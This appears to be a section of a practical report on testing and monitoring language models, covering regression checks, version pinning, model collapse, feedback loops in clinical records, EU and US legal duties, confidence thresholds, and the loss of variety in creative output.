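A hospital can look for negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, by running both versions on the same test set before it switches. The test set should consist of the hospital's own notes, with answers its doctors have agreed on. It should include cases that test unstated requirements, rare and severe cases, and every serious error the system has made before. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends scoring each category of risk separately. In its small trial of Claude models, tasks that required a strict data format changed more between versions than database and login functions, which an overall score would have hidden.

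A fixed set of test cases gradually becomes less representative of current patients, and staff may adjust the prompt until it suits those particular cases. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a set of newer cases. It also proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes between versions, for example from abstaining to answering. A change isn't necessarily bad, but someone should inspect the cases where it occurs. The measure misses cases where a wrong dose replaces a right one, because both are answers, so the hospital has to score correctness as well.

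The hospital should first run the old version twice on the same cases to see how many differences to expect from noise.

It should also decide before the test what would make it keep the old version or go back to it. A reasonable rule has three conditions:

- the new version repeatedly fails a case on a short list of critical ones, such as a missed stroke alert;
- negative flips significantly outnumber corrections in any category of risk;
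- after the switch, the error rate in the random samples exceeds a limit set in advance.

Without such a rule, people can persuade themselves to accept a bad result because the average improved. OpenAI, for example, gave favourable numbers more weight than its testers' warnings.

Sheng and Lu tried a more selective approach, which keeps both versions and sends the old one only the cases most likely to flip. They looked for signals that predict a flip, such as the new model's low confidence, but no signal worked best for every task and update. They tested small, open models, and many of the signals require access to the model's internals, so few hospitals could do this with a commercial assistant.

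### Version pinning

A supplier may change the model even if the hospital changes nothing. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes an alias, such as "gpt-4o", which the supplier can point to a newer model at any time, from a snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which is supposed to stay the same. Version pinning means using the snapshot's name and recording it with every output. The hospital should also save the prompt and settings, since changing them can alter the answers just as much.

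Outsiders can't fully verify that a snapshot stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models over the internet. All nine had versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None gave customers a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one described in the company's safety tests.

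*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found signs of change in a pinned model. Facchini asked the same snapshot of GPT-4.1 to invest in a start-up, varying only the founders' gender, origin and university. The study made 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them with identical prompts a year later. The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. The nine measured effects changed significantly as a group, but no single change passed the strictest test. A third run five weeks later showed no detectable difference from the second, which makes ordinary noise a less likely explanation. The cause is unknown, and the 2025 responses did not record which model had produced them.

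A hospital should rerun its fixed test set on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and not only when the supplier announces an update, because the model may change without notice. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats the date of a test as part of the result for the same reason.

The hospital also needs more than one measure. Facchini compared how an older DeepSeek model and its successor treated founders from elite and other universities. Among founders who received funding, the gap in the average amount between the two groups fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. But the gap in the chance of getting any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Tracking only the amounts would have made the newer model look less biased.

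Pinning lasts only as long as the supplier keeps the snapshot. Facchini found that suppliers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model, and that OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months when their policies stated six. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8, and announced this in a list of changes on its website. A hospital can't go back to a retired model, so it also needs to be able to do the work without any model. If it runs an open model on its own computers, it controls the version.

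### Fine-tuning on a model's own output

A hospital can create the conditions for model collapse by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on the hospital's own documents if the model drafted many of them.

In their radiology experiments, He and colleagues trained a model to write reports from chest X-rays. Every generation used the same 9,781 real images but learned to describe them from the previous generation's reports. After four generations, the share of reports that wrongly stated there were no acute findings had risen from 13.3% to 40.3%. Using real images therefore didn't protect the model from the effects of training on machine-written text. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the paper's figures conflict on whether the model reported collapsed lungs more or less often over time.

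Doctors would have noticed the later stages. Two doctors edited 100 discharge summaries from a similar loop until the text was fit for use. They had to rewrite 57% of the content from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% from the third and fourth generations. A hospital could get an early warning by recording how much its doctors change each draft, provided they read the drafts carefully.

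Mixing in real reports and filtering the synthetic ones helped only partly, and generating extra synthetic reports did not prevent the decline. When a quarter of the training data was real, the model used 93 distinct words if the synthetic reports were filtered and 43 if they were not. Real reports contain thousands of distinct words, so neither result would be acceptable in a hospital.

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose skills that the new training data don't cover, even if people wrote all the data. Helsedirektoratet calls this catastrophic forgetting. The fixed test set should therefore include tasks that the fine-tuning was not meant to change.

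### Model-written notes in patient records

A feedback loop can form without any training if a model reads notes that a model wrote. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using the records of 300 hospital admissions that predate language models. They inserted model-written summaries among the original notes and had seven models write an account of each patient's stay.

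The accounts got slightly worse as the amount of inserted text grew. When summaries made up half the record, the main model's accounts scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, than when copied snippets of doctors' notes took up the same space. Rerunning the model can change the score by about twice as much, but in all seven models the accounts became less similar to the doctors' own. This did not happen when a model only reworded copied notes. The damage therefore came from the content of the summaries, which a program that only looks for a machine-like style does not check.

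The second part of the study concerned diagnoses with no support in the record. A doctor may mention that a cancer could have returned only because the patient keeps asking, and call it unlikely, but a model may then present it as a diagnosis under consideration. Liu and colleagues added a tentative diagnosis to one note and checked whether it reappeared in the summary. The main model repeated it in 25% of cases if the condition often accompanied the patient's illness and in 16% if it didn't. The model nearly always described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed, and the usual measures of summary quality did not change.

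A doctor reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the doctor thought five of the seven were likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

The study covered one round of copying, but the risk could build up. If each of four later summaries had an independent 25% chance of repeating a false diagnosis, the chance that at least one would do so would be 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). The record would then mention the diagnosis at least twice, which could make it look better supported.

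### Generated text in a search index

If a system retrieves documents from a search index and staff add model-written guides and summaries to that index, the model will base later answers on them. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked a question, had the model turn one of its answers into an article, added that article to the sources and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the answers eventually became essentially the same. A single self-written article could start the process, because the models cited their own text more than other sources, even when the researchers controlled for quality.

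Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing company, and used questions with many acceptable answers, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. They also added no new human-written articles during the simulations, although doing so would probably have slowed the narrowing. Identical answers are desirable when a nurse asks for a standard dose, but dangerous when a doctor asks what might be causing an unusual set of symptoms, because the answers may no longer include the less common causes.

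Accuracy scores may not reveal that a system's sources have become less varied. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) gradually added model-written articles to the web pages available for 1,000 questions. When these articles made up 67% of the documents, they filled about 80% of the top ten search results. The share of correct answers stayed between 67% and 71%. The articles were based on the original pages and were correct more often than those pages, so accuracy did not fall as variety declined. When the researchers instead added articles with deliberate errors, a simple keyword search still placed some in the top ten, but the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them.

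### Checks on the data

The hospital should label every passage to show who or what wrote it, which model version was used, when it was written, and whether a person checked it. The label should stay after a doctor signs the note, since a signed draft may still contain the model's mistakes. The labels let the hospital leave model-written notes out of fine-tuning data and the search index, or at least calculate what share they make up. Adding labels later is much harder, because programs that detect machine-written text make errors.

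The hospital should also keep a reference set of notes that people wrote without a model. Notes from before it adopted the system are a good start, but they will become outdated as treatments change. Doctors could write a small random share of new notes without the model, which would keep the set current and show what the model's notes leave out.

General measures of variety are useful but can mislead. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list several warning signs, including fewer distinct phrases and an early decline on rare cases. In one experiment by He and colleagues, however, the vocabulary of generated eye-clinic notes grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant, and terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

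A hospital that uses a language model to write reports can monitor it by counting how often the reports mention rare findings. If fractures appear in 1% of human-written reports, about 100 of 10,000 new reports should mention one, and a count below 80 would be unusual. A finding that occurs once in 1,000 reports should appear about 10 times, but a count of 5 could easily be chance, so the hospital would have to combine several months of reports before drawing a conclusion. It should count each finding separately, because the total can stay steady while one finding is mentioned less often.

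Rare findings can also appear less often in the model's reports because fewer patients have them. To check whether the model is omitting findings, the hospital can compare the model's reports with a source that the model doesn't write, such as laboratory results or operation records. If surgeons repaired 40 hip fractures in a month and only 25 appear in the reports, the model is omitting some.

### Legal duties in the European Union

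The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring or for sorting emergency patients by urgency, and many AI-based medical devices. A tool that only drafts routine letters may not count as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. If the system continues to learn after release, developers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, defined as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This wording clearly covers a model that keeps training on its own output. It may not cover a model with fixed parameters that reads its own notes in patient records, although the harm can be similar.

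Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must inform the developer and the authorities and stop using it.

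These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 72 requires the company that offers a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life. Facchini points out that the Act sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model, which may belong to another company, so a hospital that wants notice has to get it written into the contract. None of the standard contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

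*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a new model or a changed document collection can undermine earlier test results, and that rules for regulated software may then require the company to reassess the product or notify the regulator.

### Legal duties in the United States

In the United States, the duties depend largely on whether the software is a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on such software. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate,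 as long as the software meets the other conditions.

If the software is a medical device, the manufacturer may need a new FDA review before making a significant change. The manufacturer can avoid repeated reviews by getting advance approval for a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the planned changes and how they will be tested. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. If it may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer.

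These device rules do not require anyone to monitor software that falls outside their definition of a device, so a hospital that uses such a summariser has to organise the sampling and testing itself.

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer can rely on one audit for up to a year, but models can change or become unavailable in that time. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired, a third was no longer available through the same service, and the fourth was the GPT-4.1 snapshot whose pattern of bias had changed.

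## What safety-critical use demands that creative use does not

Checking sources, testing for bias and monitoring a model all take time. The time worth spending depends mainly on the harm a wrong answer could do. A nurse who trusts a wrong dose from a model may kill a patient, while a novelist can delete a bad plot idea.

### Choosing a confidence threshold from the costs

Suppose a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L and "I don't know" changes nothing. An answer with a probability q of being right is then worth, on average,

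qG − (1 − q)L.

This is positive when q is above the confidence threshold

t = L/(L + G).

A model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t = L/(L + G), where L is the harm from a wrong answer and G is the benefit of a right one. Suppose a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. With L = 99 and G = 1, t is 0.99. A model that is 95% sure should decline, because the expected value of its answer is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4. For a plot idea, L is the half-minute the writer spends reading it, and G might be an hour of saved work. The threshold is then 0.5/60.5, or about 0.8%, so an idea with a 1% chance of being useful is worth reading.

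Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for benchmarks that follows the same rule, with G fixed at 1. They say the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A hospital knows its own application and users, so it can estimate the harm. A rough estimate is enough, because changing L from 99 to 50 or 200 only moves t from 0.99 to 0.98 or 0.995.

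A reliable check afterwards lowers the threshold t. If a pharmacist stops nine in ten wrong doses, the average loss from a wrong answer falls to 9.9 and t falls to 0.91. In one simulation, doctors corrected only about three in ten faulty replies to patients. If the pharmacist stopped wrong doses at that rate, t would still be 0.986.

Having no answer can also do harm. If that harm is A, the threshold becomes (L − A)/(L + G), which is 0.79 when A is 20. But A is that large only in an emergency when nobody can look up the dose.

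### Whether one model can be both accurate and varied

A model that answers only when it is 99% sure will leave out many true statements. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced an abstract game that computer scientists have used to study this conflict between accuracy and breadth. An opponent secretly picks a "language", an infinite set of strings that count as correct, from a numbered list of candidates, which may be infinite. The opponent reveals correct strings one at a time, and after each one the algorithm must produce a new correct string. Nobody tells the algorithm whether it was right.

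Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm eventually stops making mistakes in this game for every such list. But it may do so by producing strings from an ever narrower part of the language.

Suppose, for example, that the correct set is either all whole numbers from some starting point upward, or all whole numbers, including every negative one. The examples so far run from −5 to 20. An algorithm that always outputs a number larger than any example will never be wrong, but it will never output −6. To cover all whole numbers, it would have to output −6 at some point, which would be an error if the correct set starts at −5. More examples can't prove that the set includes every whole number, because any finite number of them fits both possibilities.

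Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. It covers every list for which no algorithm can eventually work out the correct language from examples, which includes most lists of interest. For such a list, no system in a broad class can both avoid all incorrect strings and be able to produce every correct one, however much data it gets. The theorem assumes that:

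- the training examples are all correct and include no labelled mistakes;
- the correct language is on the list;
- a computer can work out whether the trained system could ever produce a given string, which is true of any system that writes one token at a time;
- breadth means being able to produce every correct string that was not in the training data.

Later proofs reached similar conclusions without the third assumption. Weakening the fourth doesn't help much, because even a system allowed to miss a finite number of correct strings can't succeed if its range of outputs eventually stops changing.

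Kalavasis and colleagues show that a system given both correct and incorrect strings, labelled as such, can achieve accuracy and full breadth for every list in the game. In the number example, learning that −6 is wrong settles the question. They take this as evidence that feedback in post-training could reduce hallucination without narrowing the output.

An algorithm can also achieve partial breadth without such feedback. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that an algorithm can eventually stop making mistakes and still cover half of the language on average. If the examples come from only 40% of the language, the guaranteed coverage falls to 20%.

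But an average can hide large gaps. A set that skips 11 consecutive numbers starting at 1,024, 21 starting at 1,048,576, and so on, contains almost all numbers but has ever longer gaps. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) prove that for some lists, every algorithm that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions thinly covered. If such a region were a family of related rare diseases, good average coverage would do little for patients with those diseases.

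Tolerating errors does not necessarily let a model produce a wider range of correct output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs an uncountable collection of languages for which an algorithm can eventually avoid all mistakes. But no algorithm can guarantee covering more than a vanishing share of the correct language, however many mistakes it is allowed to make.

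These results describe the worst case as data grow without limit, so they don't predict how often a particular model will hallucinate. They also don't prove that one model can't serve both a hospital and a novelist. A story about a dragon is a correct response to a request for a story, and a model can decline to give a drug dose it is unsure of and still write varied fiction. The conflict between accuracy and breadth is sharpest in a single task that needs both, such as listing every possible cause of a patient's symptoms.

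### When sameness is the harm

Hallucination is the most serious failure in safety-critical work but one of the least serious in fiction, where invention is the purpose. The most serious failure in fiction is sameness. Writers can usually recognise a good idea when they read it, so they benefit from having more ideas to choose from. If each idea has a 10% chance of being good, ten unrelated ideas have a 65% chance of including at least one. If the model gives the same idea ten times in different words, the chance stays at 10%.

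AI help can make stories more alike even while it improves individual ones. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some had no AI help, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included the story's prospects as a book, by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

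But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, each story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from the AI and by 0.72 when they could get five. Both increases are modest, about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with the AI but readers get less varied stories.

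The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). Without one outlier, the reduction was 0.66.

How people use AI may matter more for variety than the AI itself. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas, and suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same assistant with the same setup. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories developed over many rounds in networks of people, AI models or both. Variety fell over time in the AI-only networks but rose in the mixed ones, which ended with the most varied stories. Nobody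 knows how widely either result applies. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users.

### How similar different models are

Switching to another model may not bring much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

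In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with 15 newer models and found a different pattern. Of 750 metaphors, 80.5% used a river, and the rest included many less common comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The models did concentrate on the river, but the second group, weaving, had largely been an illusion.

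They also showed that a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of a shared idea than it seems. Answers to the same request share a topic, a style and often a length, so even two metaphors with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic, style and length explain only part of their similarity.

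Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

### How post-training narrows stories

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Before post-training, 16 stories sampled from the same prompt were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones. Afterwards, the figure was about 2.6. Yet a judge model preferred the later stories in more than 97% of comparisons, so each story had improved while the set had narrowed, much as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

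The stories became more alike in meaning but not in vocabulary. One version's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of varied wording while their content converged, so a writer who looks only for repeated phrases would miss the convergence.

The training data seemed to matter as much as the method. Training the model to imitate two "teacher" models removed 62% of its variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Further training on answers from more sources restored some of it, but training on preferred answers then removed much of what had been restored.

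Some loss of variety is an improvement, because the model gives fewer wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, 62% of the lost variety came from eliminating wrong programs, and the rest from less variety among correct ones. But on a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss was among correct answers. A fall in variety is therefore ambiguous until someone checks how much of it was among correct answers and how much among wrong ones.

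Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. Their main evidence is that switching off the model's written reasoning did not restore variety, but they did not try rewording the prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues did try this, for example by asking for the work of a poet known for startling images. Among the answers they could classify, the most effective wordings reduced the share with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that rise could be due to chance. Rewording is worth a writer's time, but it may produce more unusual versions of the same few ideas.

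### Stereotyped characters

Bias matters in both kinds of use, but in a hospital it can lead to weaker pain relief for women, while in fiction it usually leads to stock characters. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the recurring names, settings and professions in model-written stories to the preference data used in post-training rather than to the pretraining text.

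To check for stereotypes, a writer can ask for 100 short scenes with a surgeon, a nurse and a thief, specify nothing else, and count the characters' sexes, names and ways of speaking. The writer can also change one detail about a character and see whether the character's role changes. Models have linked African American English with words such as "suspicious" and "aggressive", so a model may make a character who speaks it a villain without being asked.

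The standard for creative output is looser than for medical output. A novelist may want an all-female crew or a bigoted narrator, and fiction does not have to match population figures. How often each group appears matters more to a publisher that generates thousands of reading passages for schools, because children will meet the same pattern repeatedly.

### Brainstorming hazards for a safety review

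Some tasks have a creative part and a safety-critical part, and each needs its own threshold. In an engineering safety review, engineers first list what could go wrong and then rate how serious each hazard is. Suppose a false hazard wastes ten minutes of an engineer's time, while a real one that the team had missed is worth 2,000 minutes. A hazard is then worth suggesting if the chance that it is real exceeds 10/2,010, or about 0.5%. Rating a hazard as harmless needs a threshold closer to the one for a drug dose, because a wrong rating can remove a safeguard.

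*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on both parts, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It used 3,000 real analyses from the car industry, all about cars whose motors deliver power the driver did not ask for. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, engineers describe the dangerous event and who is at risk. They then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. A table in the standard converts these three ratings into a safety level. The lowest result, "QM", means the hazard needs no special safety requirements.

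When shown three worked examples, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. But no model scored above 0.20 for explaining how the situation would lead to the dangerous event. Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, but these often left out the circumstances that made the situation dangerous. Another language model assigned the scores, but they closely matched engineers' scores on a sample of 180 answers.

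The models did badly at assigning safety levels. The best score was 0.261 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally, where 1 is perfect. The models wrongly gave a QM rating, which means no safety level is needed, to 14.9% of the hazards that needed one. Asking them to reason step by step raised this share to 41.0%. For hazards at the most serious level in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

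A team that chose its set-up by accuracy alone could pick one that dismisses more serious hazards. With step-by-step reasoning, one Qwen model's accuracy rose from 24% to 53%, the highest in the study, probably because QM is a common correct answer. The test covers only one type of malfunction, and newer models may do better, but none of its results support letting a model rate risks unsupervised.

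The model's list is still worth having if it doesn't replace the engineers' own thinking. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one test in which 64% of a model's hazard responses contained useful information and another in which only 19% to 37% of its scenarios were valid. Both results are far above a threshold of 0.5%.

Siddique worries that engineers who read the model's list first may think only in its categories, spend their time checking its entries instead of searching for other hazards, and doubt any hazard that isn't on it. Managers may also allow less time because the first draft took minutes. The paper is theoretical, and its figures for these effects are estimates.

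Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a model finds 50%. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find 85% (1 − 0.3 × 0.5). If reading the model's list first cuts the engineer's own share to 40%, the total falls to 70% (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), no better than the engineer alone.

Engineers should write their own list of hazards first and then ask the model what is missing. Siddique warns that they may still be tempted to drop hazards that the model doesn't confirm, so the team should require a written reason for every deletion. One-line prompts such as "list hazards" often produce inconsistently structured output, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*. The prompt should therefore ask the model to tie each hazard to a component and a situation, which makes the list easier to review.

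### A historical novel and a patient leaflet

Most sentences in a historical novel need no checking because the author is free to invent them. But readers expect the real background to be right, and a nurse who gives penicillin in 1916, twelve years before its discovery, will annoy some of them. If such an error harms the novel three times as much as a correct detail improves it, t is 0.75 and a quick search is enough. Claims about real people need more care, since an invented crime could harm someone living and lead to a lawsuit. An afterword that tells readers which events happened is non-fiction, so the author should check every statement in it.

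In a patient leaflet, the tone and the comparisons can vary, but every instruction has to be right. A hospital could ask a language model for ten explanations of why patients should finish a course of antibiotics, choose the clearest and check it against the guideline. The check has to come after the last rewording, because simplifying a sentence can remove a condition such as "unless you have kidney disease".

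A mistake in a leaflet reaches every reader, so checking the leaflet once benefits them all. If 5,000 patients receive it, four hours of expert review comes to less than three seconds per patient. The hospital therefore has no reason to check only a sample of the claims, as it might if it had 10,000 separate summaries to review.

### Failures and checks by use

When a task mixes creative and safety-critical use, each part needs the check that fits it. The factual background of a novel needs only the light check for creative work, while the dose in a medicine leaflet needs the full check.

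| Failure and use | What to check | How often | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination**, safety-critical | Each claim that someone will act on, against a source the model did not write, and what the answer leaves out | Before anyone acts on an answer, plus a random sample every month | The error rate passes a limit chosen in advance, or the model repeatedly fails a critical case |
| **Hallucination**, creative | Statements about real people, and facts that readers will take as true | Once, before publication | The author can't confirm a damaging claim about a real person, and cuts it |
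| **Bias**, safety-critical | Pairs of cases that differ in one detail, and missed cases in each group | Before first use, after every change to the model or prompt, and on a schedule | An unjustified gap that could seriously harm people remains after attempts to fix it |
| **Bias**, creative | Characters' sexes, names, jobs and speech, counted over many texts | Once per book, or for every batch at a publisher | One group keeps getting the same role, whatever the prompt |
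| **Sameness**, safety-critical | Whether lists of causes or hazards leave out whole categories | With each run of the fixed test set | The lists keep missing a serious item that experts know about |
| **Sameness**, creative | Ten or more answers to one request, compared by idea and not by wording | At the start of each project | Reworded prompts bring no new ideas, and the writer carries on without the model |
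| **Model collapse**, safety-critical | Counts of rare findings against records the model does not write, and the share of machine-written text in the training data | Monthly, and before any retraining | A rare finding disappears from the model's reports but not from the other records |
| **Model collapse**, creative | The range of stories from the old and new versions, for anyone who trains their own model | Before each new version replaces the old one | The new version's range is clearly narrower |
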